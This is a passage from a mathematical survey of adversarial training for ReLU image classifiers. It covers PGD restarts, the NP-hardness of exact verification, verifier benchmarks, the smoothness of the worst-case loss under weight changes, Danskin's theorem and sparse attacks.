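with input $x=0$, label $+1$ and $\epsilon=1$, so the perturbed input may lie anywhere from $-1$ to $1$. At $x=0$ the score is 2. It falls to the right with slope 1, so PGD with small steps moves right and stops at $x=1$, where the score is 1 and the answer is still correct. To the left the score first rises, to 2.5 at $x=-0.5$. There the second unit switches on, and the score drops steeply to $-1$ at $x=-1$. The worst-case perturbation is $-1$, the opposite of what the gradient suggests, and it changes the answer.

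Random restarts help in one dimension. A start drawn uniformly from the ball falls to the left of $-0.5$ a quarter of the time and then leads to the right answer, so twenty restarts all fail only about 0.3% of the time. If the network instead has 100 inputs and its score is the average of $f$ over them, PGD under the L-infinity norm treats each coordinate separately, so from a random start about 25 coordinates end at $-1$ and 75 at $1$. The final score is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.09 between restarts, while the true minimum is still $-1$. Any two restarts end at points that differ in more than a third of the coordinates, yet their losses nearly agree. Mądry and colleagues also found distant endpoints with similar losses when they used restarts on real images. In this example, the similar losses don't show that the search has come near the worst case.

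### How hard the exact answer is

The 100-input network is still easy for anyone who looks at its weights, because its coordinates do not interact. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, a technical report, describes a small network in which they do. Start from a graph, a set of points with edges between some pairs, and give the network one input per point. Two ReLU units per edge compute the distance between its two inputs, and the network adds up the distances:

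$$g(x)=\sum_{\text{edges } ij}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-x_i)\big)=\sum_{\text{edges } ij}|x_i-x_j|.$$

If every input ranges from 0 to 1, the possible inputs form a cube, which is an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around its centre. With the other inputs fixed, $g$ is convex in each input, so moving that input to at least one of 0 and 1 doesn't lower $g$. So $g$ reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube. Each corner divides the points into two groups, and $g$ counts the edges between them. Maximising $g$ is therefore MaxCut, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

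For a triangle, the maximum is 2. Any input whose smallest coordinate is 0 and whose largest is 1 reaches it, so the maximisers form a closed loop along six edges of the cube. At the centre of the cube, all six units are at their kinks and the gradient is undefined.

The standard reference for this kind of hardness is Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. They consider verification, the problem of deciding whether any input in a given set makes the network's output violate a given condition, and reduce a logic problem called 3-SAT to it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. For inputs $q_1,q_2,q_3$ equal to 0 or 1, the expression

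$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network computes this for each clause and adds the results, so the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

Real inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues add units to exclude these values, but the units do not work as printed because they allow $x=0.5$, which would count as satisfying every clause. The theorem still holds. Soltanalian constructs a network with one hidden layer and four ReLU units per clause, whose maximum over the cube is $(m-u)/3$, where $m$ is the number of clauses and $u$ is the smallest number that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

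If a formula gave the worst-case perturbation of every ReLU network and a computer could evaluate it in polynomial time, it could be used to solve 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. So no such formula exists unless P = NP, even for networks with a single hidden layer. This doesn't prove that the worst-case perturbation is hard to compute for trained networks. The proof uses networks built to encode logic problems, and there is no obvious reason to expect a network trained on photographs to encode one.

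Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, Soltanalian shows that the hard cases do not need finely tuned weights. Even after Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$ is added to every weight and bias, and the results are clipped and rounded, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every such network. However, an adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

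### What exact methods can reach

Trained networks are often far easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, which allow up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, patterns of active and inactive units. Reluplex proved that 41 of the networks satisfy one safety property, using about 1.5 million case splits in total. Each split is a guess that a particular unit is active or inactive, and Reluplex left most units unsplit on any branch of the search. However, the running time rose quickly with the perturbation radius. Around one input, proving that no L-infinity perturbation changed the advice took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 221 at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05 and 14,560 at 0.1.

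A larger ball contains the kinks of more units. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the computational complexity of MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming, as exponential in the number of unstable units. A unit is unstable if it is active for some perturbations in the ball and inactive for others. Stable units add little computation because each is linear over the whole ball.

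*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of six CNN-7 convolutional image classifiers, all trained to make proofs about them easier. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about single test images and ran out of time on 2,994 of them. It timed out most often, on 14.3% of questions, for a wide CIFAR-10 network with $\epsilon=2/255$. For a network of the same design with $\epsilon=8/255$, the rate was only 1.3%, probably because training against the larger ball left fewer unstable units. But this network was also less accurate, classifying 57.7% of clean images correctly, against 85.4% for the other.

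The competition also included residual networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers and two vision transformers. The proposers had cut the transformers down to two or three layers because transformers are difficult to verify, and the questions about them used $\epsilon=1/255$. The questions about the competition's largest network, which had 138 million parameters, ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image.

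A verifier checks whether any perturbation in the ball changes the network's prediction. Mixed-integer programming can also find the smallest perturbation that does. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses it to compute, for each wrong class, the smallest L-infinity perturbation that raises that class's score to match the correct class's. Adversarial training instead requires the worst-case perturbation for every example in every batch. Even at one second per example, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 14 hours on one machine.

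### Singular vectors inside one linear region

Researchers have found shorter descriptions by restricting how the network behaves within the ball. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, assume that the ball lies inside one linear region. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores and $J(x)$ its Jacobian, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input. Then

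$$F(x+\delta)-F(x)=J(x)\,\delta.$$

The attack maximises the size of this change in the scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. When both the perturbation and the change in scores are measured in the L2 norm, the worst-case perturbation is $\pm\epsilon v_1$, where $v_1$ is the leading singular vector of $J(x)$, the unit vector that $J(x)$ stretches most.

A computer can find $v_1$ by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $J^\top J and rescales it. If $J$ stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second alone, a starting vector of $(1,1)$ points along $(9,1)$ after one round and $(81,1)$ after two. Roth and colleagues prove that projected gradient ascent on the change in scores is exactly the power method in the limit of infinite step size, where the projection keeps only the latest gradient. They use this result to explain why training against one-step attacks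 protects poorly against iterative ones, because one round usually doesn't find the leading direction.

The theorem covers all nine pairings of L1, L2 and L-infinity for the perturbation and the change in scores. For three of the pairings, computing the maximum is NP-hard even though the map is linear. With an L-infinity ball and an L2 measure of the change, for example, the problem is to choose a sign for every pixel, similar to choosing a side for every point in MaxCut. In such cases the theorem equates two iterative procedures, and neither is guaranteed to reach the true maximum.

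The single-region assumption is more accurate for some networks than for others. On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network stayed close to linear over the whole ball used in its training, even along adversarial directions, while an ordinarily trained network was much less linear. Adversarial training also enlarged the linear regions around test images, though not around random points in the input space. The assumption is therefore more reliable after adversarial training than at its start. Even where it holds, $v_1$ differs between inputs, so finding the adversarial distribution still takes a separate computation for each one.

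### An analytic perturbation without the norm constraint

Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, derive an explicit expression for the perturbation that repeated gradient steps produce. They assume that the attack does not significantly change which units are active, and they drop the norm constraint. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $H$ its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, both at the clean input. To second order, the gradient at $x+\delta$ is $g+H\delta$, so ascent with step size $\alpha$ follows

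$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\alpha\,(g+H\delta_t).$$

Along an eigenvector $v_i$ of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, this is a recursion for a single number. Solving it and adding up the directions gives, after $m$ steps,

$$\delta_m=\sum_i \frac{(1+\alpha\lambda_i)^m-1}{\lambda_i}\,(g^\top v_i)\,v_i.$$

For many tiny steps, the fraction approaches $(e^{\beta\lambda_i}-1)/\lambda_i$ with $\beta=\alpha m$. Suppose two eigenvalues are 2 and 0.1, and the gradient has equal components along both eigenvectors. At $\beta=0.1$, the perturbation's components are 0.111 and 0.101, so it points nearly along the gradient. At $\beta=2$, they are 26.8 and 2.2, so it points mostly along the leading eigenvector.

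With only two classes, if no unit switches, the loss depends on the input only through $w_S^\top x$, so the gradient and the only Hessian eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue both lie along $w_S$. The dual-norm formula already gives this direction under L2, so the new formula adds only a length, which the norm ball would fix anyway. With $K$ classes, the Hessian can have up to $K-1$ nonzero eigenvalues, and the new formula describes how the attack turns between the directions of their eigenvectors.

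The exponential growth must also level off once the attack has made the score badly wrong, because the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the input is never longer than $w_S$. Cheng and colleagues observed roughly exponential growth on networks trained on MNIST, measuring an attack's progress relative to the number of steps it needed to succeed.

They justify dropping the constraint by noting that training often uses attacks too weak to reach it. However, the usual CIFAR-10 attack has more than enough steps to move a pixel to its limit. For L2 and L-infinity attacks, they rescale the unconstrained perturbation, but rescaling cannot in general reproduce the L-infinity pattern in which every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$. They report a good fit to real perturbations on sixteen ReLU networks. They also acknowledge that the analysis assumes units do not switch, and they call this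 switching chaotic and unpredictable in real multi-step attacks.

### Networks with random weights

The problem is also simpler while a network's weights are still random. Suppose a wide network has one hidden layer and its input has $d$ coordinates of typical size 1, so the input's length is about $\sqrt d$. Each hidden weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance $1/d$, which gives each hidden unit's weighted sum a typical size of 1. The network's score is the sum of the $m$ hidden units' outputs, each multiplied by a random sign, divided by $\sqrt m$. The signs largely cancel, so the score has typical size 0.7. Its gradient with respect to the input also has length about 0.7.

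A gradient step of length around 1 therefore typically brings the score to zero, and a slightly longer one flips its sign. A CIFAR-10 image has $d=3072$ values, so the input's length is about 55 and the step is around 2% of that. The linear approximation is good over this distance because the step changes each unit's weighted sum by only about $1/\sqrt d$, and few units cross their kinks. Daniely and Shacham, Bubeck and colleagues, Bartlett and colleagues, and Montanari and Wu (*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, 2022) prove versions of this result, in which a small gradient step flips the output of a random network with high probability.

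A gradient step that flips the output may not be the worst-case perturbation, because another perturbation of the same size may raise the loss further. These theorems also don't conflict with Soltanalian's, in which an adversary chooses the weights, a small amount of noise is added to them, and the verifier must give an exact answer every time.

The calculation also depends on the weights being independent of one another and of the input. Training removes both kinds of independence. It aligns the hidden units' contributions on the training data so that they no longer cancel, and the score can be large compared with its gradient. Adversarial training goes further by selecting weights for which small perturbations fail. Roth and colleagues found that it substantially reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, which measure how strongly a network responds to small changes. In a very wide network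 trained in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move, more of the random-weight analysis may still hold.

Under L-infinity, the same calculation for a random network suggests that changing every coordinate by about 2% of its typical size is enough to flip a typical score. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 classifiers for $\epsilon=8/255$, which is about 3% of the full brightness range. The more robust one has a certified accuracy of 35.5%, which is the share of test images on which the verifier proved that the network's answer is correct for every perturbation in the ball.

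## How the worst-case perturbation moves when the weights change

For a fixed example, the perturbed input $x'(\theta)=T_\theta(x,y)$ is a function of the weights. If this function can jump across the norm ball, a description of the adversarial distribution that is accurate at one training step can be wrong at the next.

When the worst-case input $x'$ jumps, the gradient that training follows usually jumps too. Let $M(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss on one example. By Danskin's theorem, which the next section covers, wherever the worst-case perturbation is unique, the gradient of $M$ equals the ordinary gradient $\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x',y)$ with $x'$ held fixed.

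### A bound that leaves room for jumps

Liu and colleagues assume that the ordinary loss is well behaved: its gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most $C_{\theta\theta}$ per unit change in the weights, and by at most $C_{\theta x}$ per unit change in the input. They compare two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with perturbed inputs $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. Changing the weights first and the input second gives

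$$\|\nabla M(\theta_1)-\nabla M(\theta_2)\| \le C_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + C_{\theta x}\|x_1'-x_2'\| \le C_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\epsilon\, C_{\theta x}.$$

The last step holds because two points in the same ball are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. Averaging over the training set gives the same bound for the robust training loss. The constant $2\epsilon C_{\theta x}$ does not shrink as $\theta_2$ approaches $\theta_1$, so the bound allows the gradient to jump. The worst-case loss cannot jump, because the limit on how fast the ordinary loss changes with the weights also applies to it.

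Gradients at neighbouring weights can differ abruptly, and by more when $\epsilon$ is larger. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering and illustrate it with a single weight $\theta$, the input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. The worst-case input is $1+\epsilon$ for positive $\theta$ and $1-\epsilon$ for negative $\theta$, so the worst-case loss has a kink at $\theta=0$. With $\epsilon=0.6$, the slope of this loss is 0.2 just left of the kink and 0.8 just right of it. With $\epsilon=1.2$, the slopes are $-0.1$ and $1.1$, so the minimum is at the kink.

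They also study what scattering does to stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a random batch. For a long run of $T$ steps with step size $1/(C_{\theta\theta}\sqrt T)$, their theorem states that the gradient is longer than $\gamma\epsilon C_{\theta x}$ with probability below

$$\frac{4}{\gamma^2-2\gamma+4}.$$

The last lines of the proof lead to $4/(\gamma-2)^2$, which is a weaker bound than the printed one. At $\gamma=4$ the printed formula gives one third, while the corrected one gives 1, which rules nothing out. With $\epsilon=0$ the theorem implies that the gradients vanish, as they should for a smooth loss. But the theorem only limits how often gradients can be large. It can't establish that they ever are, so it doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that gradients do not vanish in adversarial training.

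ReLU networks violate the assumptions because their gradients already jump when a unit switches on or off. Liu and colleagues account for these jumps by adding two constants to the bound, in addition to the term $2\epsilon C_{\theta x}$.

### When the perturbed input moves continuously

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, object that a constant in an upper bound does not prove that the loss is non-smooth. The second inequality above replaces the distance between $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ with its largest possible value, and so ignores how the perturbed input depends on the weights. Their Lemma 1 keeps that dependence. If $x'$ moves by at most $C$ per unit change in the weights (in other words, if it is Lipschitz with constant $C$), the first inequality gives

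$$\|\nabla M(\theta_1)-\nabla M(\theta_2)\| \le (C_{\theta\theta}+C\,C_{\theta x})\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|,$$

and the worst-case loss is smooth. Liu and colleagues do explain that kinks occur where the perturbed input changes abruptly, but their proposition does not show that it ever does.

For a two-class linear classifier with no intercept, the dual-norm formula settles the matter. Under L2 the perturbed input is $x-\epsilon y\,w/\|w\|_2$. Lengthening $w$ leaves it in place, and turning $w$ moves it along a sphere. Lemma 2 states that if both weight vectors have length at least $r$, then

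$$\|x'(w_1)-x'(w_2)\|_2 \le \frac{\epsilon}{r}\,\|w_1-w_2\|_2.$$

With $w=(3,-4)$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, rotating $w$ slightly moves the perturbed input by 0.1 per unit change in the weights. With $w=(0.3,-0.4)$ the rate is 1, and it grows without limit as the weights approach zero. The worst-case loss is therefore smooth away from the origin. At the origin the logistic loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, so training that starts below this value and never raises the loss cannot reach the origin.

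Lemma 3 covers the L-infinity ball, where the perturbation is $-\epsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. As long as no weight changes sign, the perturbed input stays the same and the worst-case loss is as smooth as the ordinary loss. When a weight changes sign, the perturbed input jumps by $2\epsilon$ in that coordinate, however little the weight changed. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and label $+1$, moving $w$ from $(0.01,-4)$ to $(-0.01,-4)$ changes the perturbation from $(-0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$.

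Sign changes matter because training can move weights toward the points where they occur. Kanai and colleagues plot the worst-case loss for 100 random points whose label depends only on the first of two coordinates. The second coordinate can only do harm under attack, so its best weight is zero, where the kink is. The weights of weak features in general may approach this kink, since adversarial training shrinks them, as Chalasani and colleagues proved for single-layer models.

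*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) locates the kinks for linear regression under all three norms. The L2 loss has a kink where all the weights are zero, and the L-infinity loss has one wherever any weight is zero. The L1 loss has kinks where two weights tie in absolute value, though strictly only a tie for the largest absolute value produces one. For example, with $w=(3,-4)$, the L1 attack on a classifier moves its whole budget from the second coordinate to the first once the first weight exceeds 4. If training mixes attacks from all three balls, the loss has the kinks of all three.

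Regression has another source of jumps, which doesn't show in Xiao and colleagues' formula because the formula combines all the residuals into one length. When the regression hyperplane passes through a training example, the residual changes sign and the perturbation jumps a distance of $2\epsilon$ to the opposite side of the ball, even under L2. The continuity in Lemma 2 depends on the classification loss as well as on the norm.

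### A jump that attains the bound

A loss with one input and one weight shows the jump in its simplest form. Take

$$L(\theta,x+d) = (x+d)^2+\theta\,(x+d)$$

at $x=0$, with $d$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The loss is convex in $d$, so only the two ends can be worst, and their losses are $\epsilon^2+\theta\epsilon$ and $\epsilon^2-\theta\epsilon$. The maximiser is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$, and hence

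$$M(\theta)=\epsilon^2+\epsilon|\theta|, \qquad M'(\theta)=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)\quad(\theta\neq0).$$

With $\epsilon=0.5$, moving $\theta$ from $-0.001$ to $0.001$ takes both the perturbed input and the gradient from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. The ordinary loss is a polynomial and meets all the smoothness assumptions. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $x+d$, so $C_{\theta\theta}=0$ and $C_{\theta x}=1$, and the bound of Liu and colleagues is exactly $2\epsilon$, the same size as the jump in the gradient. Kanai and colleagues are right that the bound alone does not prove that the gradient jumps, but this example shows that no tighter bound follows from the same assumptions.

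The gradients in this example also do not vanish. If gradient descent starts at $\theta=0.03$ with learning rate 0.1, each step has length 0.05, so the weight alternates forever between $0.03$ and $-0.02$. A smaller learning rate brings the weight closer to zero, but the gradient still has length 0.5.

### Maximisers inside the ball

For a general network there is no formula for $x'$, but there may be one for how $x'$ responds to a small change in the weights. Suppose the maximiser lies strictly inside the ball. The constraint then has no effect on it, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is zero there. This must remain true after a small change $d\theta$, so the two contributions to the change in that gradient must cancel:

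$$\nabla_x^2 L\;dx' + \nabla_\theta\nabla_x L\;d\theta = 0.$$

If the input Hessian $\nabla_x^2L$ is invertible, the implicit function theorem turns this into

$$\frac{dx'}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla_x^2 L\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\nabla_x L.$$

The mixed derivative $\nabla_\theta\nabla_xL$ measures how much a change in the weights tilts the loss at its peak, and the Hessian measures how sharply the peak curves. The same tilt moves a flat peak farther than a sharp one. If every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most $-c$, Kanai and colleagues show that $x'$ moves by at most $C_{\theta x}/c$ per unit change in the weights. The worst-case loss is then smooth nearby, with constant

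$$C_{\theta\theta}+\frac{C_{\theta x}^2}{c}.$$

Xiao and colleagues obtain a constant of the same form by assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the input.

Changing the curvature of the quadratic example illustrates the formula. Let the loss at $x=0$ be $\theta d-\tfrac a2 d^2$ with $a>0$, which now has a peak. The maximiser is $\theta/a$, which moves at rate $1/a$ until it reaches the edge of the ball and stops. With $a=2$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, it moves from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ without jumping as $\theta$ goes from $-1$ to $1$.

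ReLU networks have no peaks of this kind. The usual losses are convex within each linear region, so a strict maximum inside the ball has to lie where regions meet. Networks with smooth activations can have such peaks inside the ball. Kanai and colleagues plot the worst-case loss for one unit with the swish activation, $u\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(u)$, whose lowest value is about $-0.28$, at $u\approx-1.28$. For some weights, the L-infinity attack can bring $u$ to this value without using its whole budget. The worst-case loss is the same for all these weights, so it has no kinks there.

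### Maximisers on the boundary

When the L2 constraint does bind, the input gradient at the maximiser is parallel to the perturbation $\delta$ and points out of the ball. Let $\mu$ be the length of that gradient. Kanai and colleagues apply the implicit function theorem to this condition together with $\|\delta\|_2=\epsilon$. Eliminating the multiplier from their equations leaves the movement along the sphere:

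$$d\delta = \Big(\frac{\mu}{\epsilon}I - H_T\Big)^{-1} P\,\nabla_\theta\nabla_x L\;d\theta,$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions tangent to the sphere and $H_T$ is the input Hessian restricted to them. A steep loss at the boundary (large $\mu$) holds the perturbation in place, and a shallow one lets it slide easily. For the linear classifier $H_T$ is zero, and the formula gives the rate $\epsilon/\|w\|_2$ from Lemma 2. As long as the matrix in brackets stays well away from singular, the worst-case loss is smooth near that maximiser.

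This proof requires a twice-differentiable norm, which rules out L-infinity, but some L-infinity cases are still easy. For example, the maximiser may be a corner of the L-infinity ball where every component of the input gradient points outwards. A small enough change in the weights does not change the signs of these components, so the local maximiser stays at that corner. The analysis becomes difficult when one of the components reaches zero.

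### Ties between distant maximisers

All these results follow one local maximiser, and the worst case can switch to another. The two-unit network in the previous section shows how. Replace its weight of 8 by $k$:

$$f(x) = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-0.5),$$

with input $0$, label $+1$ and $\epsilon=1$. The score is 1 at $x=1$ and $3-k/2$ at $x=-1$, and the lower of these is the minimum over the ball whenever $k$ is positive. For $k$ above 4 the worst-case perturbation is therefore $-1$, and for $k$ below 4 it is $+1$. At $k=4$ it crosses the whole ball. Neither of the two candidates moves as $k$ changes, so the response formulas give no warning of the switch.

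Adversarial training can create such ties. If $k$ is the only weight that training adjusts, training lowers $k$ until just past the tie and then stops, because the worst case is now at $x=1$, where $k$ has no effect on the score. Minimising a maximum tends to produce ties, since it lowers the highest peak until another is level with it. The restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran on real images ended far apart in the ball with nearly equal losses, which suggests that near-ties are common in trained networks too.

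Kanai and colleagues accept that several local maxima can make the worst-case loss non-smooth even under L2. They also expect PGD to produce jumps under L-infinity, which they attribute to its projection step. But that projection is clipping, which is continuous. The discontinuity comes from the sign of the gradient, because a tiny change in the weights can flip the sign and reverse the step. Kanai and colleagues agree with Liu and colleagues that the adversarial loss is non-smooth more often than the ordinary loss, but they disagree about where and why.

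### Flat losses and mobile perturbations

Many defences try to flatten the loss as a function of the input, so that no perturbation can raise it much. Kanai and colleagues point out that flattening lowers the curvature $c$, which increases the constant $C_{\theta\theta}+C_{\theta x}^2/c$. They suggest that this may help explain why adversarial training is harder than ordinary training even where the adversarial loss is smooth.

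This happens in the quadratic example when $a$ is lowered from 2 to 0.1, which reduces the curvature by a factor of 20. The perturbed input then crosses the ball while $\theta$ changes by only 0.1 instead of 2, and the Lipschitz constant of the gradient rises from 0.5 to 10. As $a$ approaches zero, the crossing becomes a jump.

Flattening the loss does not have to raise the gradient's Lipschitz constant, though. The argument that it does draws its conclusion from an upper bound, a step Kanai and colleagues criticised in the earlier paper. Multiplying the whole loss by 0.1 flattens it and divides the curvature, the mixed derivative and the gradient's Lipschitz constant by ten, but leaves the maximiser $\theta/a$ where it was. The effect of flattening depends on how the square of the mixed derivative changes relative to the curvature, and their experiments do not measure that ratio in a deep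 network.

### Tests on trained networks

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\epsilon$. During the first 2,000 updates, a larger $\epsilon$ gave smaller gradients, and the weights moved away from their starting point more slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, the order reversed, with the batch gradient almost zero in ordinary training and growing with $\epsilon$ in adversarial training. Small networks trained on MNIST behaved the same way. These results are consistent with gradient scattering but may have a simpler cause. A network that cannot fit its perturbed examples has sizeable gradients on individual batches even where the average gradient is zero.

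They also estimated the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, which measure how quickly the loss gradient changes. The top 20 were larger for larger $\epsilon$, even after normalising for the overall scale of the loss.

In their most direct test, they moved the trained weights a short distance in opposite directions along a line, ran PGD at both ends, and compared the two perturbations of each training image by cosine similarity. The perturbations were nearly the same along a random line but much less similar along the direction in which the loss curves most, where the robust error also rose sharply. The perturbations of a deep network therefore change a lot with some changes in the weights and hardly at all with most others. However, comparing only the two endpoints doesn't show whether the perturbations jump or move quickly but continuously.

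Both papers propose and test a remedy. Liu and colleagues' periodic adversarial scheduling starts with $\epsilon=0$ and gradually raises it to its target. It resets $\epsilon$ and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150 of 200, then combines the models from the end of each of the three periods. The table shows ResNet-18's robust error on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$, against 100 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

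| Schedule for $\epsilon$ | One model | Three models, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 57.3% | 50.3% |
| Linear increase | 55.7% | 49.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the resets and the combination of three models, which also helps with a constant $\epsilon$. Increasing $\epsilon$ gradually adds 1.6 points for a single model and 0.6 for three. Its benefit is clearer on MNIST with $\epsilon=0.4$, where it made training work over a wider range of learning rates. The narrowest networks failed to converge with a constant $\epsilon$ but reached competitive results when it increased gradually. Increasing the learning rate gradually did not help in the same way.

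Kanai and colleagues instead smooth the loss over nearby weights with an existing method, EntropySGD. It replaces the loss $R(\theta)$ by

$$-\log\int \exp\Big(-R(\theta')-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta'\|_2^2\Big)\,d\theta',$$

where $\gamma$ sets how near the other weights $\theta'$ must be to count. The gradient of this expression is $\gamma$ times the difference between $\theta$ and a weighted average of the $\theta'$. Kanai and colleagues prove that this gradient is Lipschitz on any bounded set of weights if the original loss is non-negative, even if that loss has kinks. In the jump example, the weights on either side of zero balance, so the smoothed gradient passes through zero instead of leaping over it. For a deep network the program estimates the average from 20 or 30 noisy training steps, and runs PGD afresh in each.

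EntropySGD raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 48.0% to 49.2%, and a wider network's from 51.9% to 53.3%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it raised accuracy against PGD from 53.1% to 59.1%. These are averages over three runs. It is less certain that smoothing caused the gains. The smoothed loss took too much computation to evaluate for deep networks, and plots showed that EntropySGD did not necessarily flatten the original loss around the trained weights. The method also reduced overfitting, which alone could explain the higher test accuracy.

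### Sparse attacks

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) extends the smoothness analysis to sparse attacks, which may change only a few pixels but may change each of them by any amount. The set of allowed perturbations is not convex. If the attack may change only one pixel, the midpoint between changes to two different pixels is not allowed, because it alters both. When a change in the weights makes a different pixel the most damaging one to alter, the worst-case perturbation has to jump to that pixel.

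The possible jumps are also longer. The usual training budget on CIFAR-10 is 120 pixels, or 360 colour values. Two perturbed versions of one image can therefore differ in 720 values, each by up to the full brightness range of 1, so their L2 distance can reach about 27. With the usual radii, the maximum L2 distance is about 7 for the L1 ball, 3.5 for L-infinity and 1 for L2.

Zhong and colleagues prove a bound like that of Liu and colleagues. It has a term proportional to the distance between the two perturbations and a constant term that remains even if the perturbation does not move, so it cannot establish a jump. Their measurements are consistent with the distances. The top eigenvalues of the weight Hessian were larger for a sparse attack on a single pixel than for the usual L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. But each of the four networks was trained with a different method, so the norm may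 not be the only cause of the difference.

The practical problem is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks, which take little compute, resists those attacks but fails against stronger ones. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on one-step sparse attacks had 0.0% accuracy against a strong sparse attack on 20 pixels, compared with 36.2% after training on 20-step attacks. Zhong and colleagues found that scaling the one-step perturbations down to various fractions of their size did not reveal the failure, since the network still classified at least 69% of the images correctly. They conclude that the one-step attack fails because it changes the wrong pixels, not because it changes them by the wrong amount.

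The paper tests two ways of smoothing the loss. One mixes the clean loss with the adversarial loss, which reduces the part of the paper's bound that depends on the perturbation's movement. The other uses soft labels, which spread some probability over the wrong classes. According to the paper's theorems, soft labels limit how fast the loss changes with the weights but do not change the bound on gradient jumps. In one-step training, the mixed loss alone reached 2.6% robust accuracy, and soft labels with adaptive weights on the examples reached 29.3%. Combining both with random noise on the images reached 63.0% after 50 minutes of training, compared with 65.5% for a 20-step version that took more than five hours. Since the mixed loss, which targets the jumps, did little by itself, these results are weak evidence that the jumps cause the overfitting.

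## Whether a step against the current perturbation lowers the worst-case loss

Jumps in the gradient would do little harm if every training step still lowered the robust risk, but a step may not. Each step is designed to lower the loss on perturbations computed before it. After the step, a different perturbation may be the worst one, and the step may have raised the loss there. Danskin's theorem, an optimisation result from the 1960s, gives the rate at which the worst-case loss changes when the perturbation can change with the weights.

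### Danskin's theorem

For one example, write $g_\delta=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ for the weight gradient at the perturbation $\delta$, and $M(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss. The version of the theorem in the appendix of Mądry and colleagues requires a compact set of perturbations, which every norm ball is, and a loss that is differentiable in the weights for each perturbation, with a gradient that is continuous in the weights and the perturbation together. Then $M$ has a derivative in every direction $h$, namely

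$$M'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} h^\top g_\delta,$$

where $\Delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all worst-case perturbations at $\theta$. If several perturbations tie, a small step changes their losses at different rates, and the one whose loss rises fastest (or falls slowest) becomes the new maximum. The derivative is one-sided, so $M$ can rise along both $h$ and $-h$, as $|\theta|$ does at zero.

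If there is only one worst-case perturbation, the formula reduces to $h^\top g_\delta$, and $g_\delta$ is the gradient of $M$. Goodfellow and colleagues' update ignored how the perturbation changes with the weights, and in this case doing so causes no first-order error. This is because the input gradient is zero at a maximiser inside the ball, and at one on a smooth boundary the perturbation can only move along directions in which the loss is flat to first order.

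The derivative of the worst-case loss $M$ along $-g_\delta$ is $-\|g_\delta\|^2$, so a short enough step lowers the loss. If the gradient of $M$ changes by at most $K$ per unit change in the weights, any learning rate below $2/K$ makes the step short enough. In the quadratic example of the previous section, flattening the loss raised $K$ from 0.5 to 10, which lowers this limit from 4 to 0.2.

### A corollary that fails at ties

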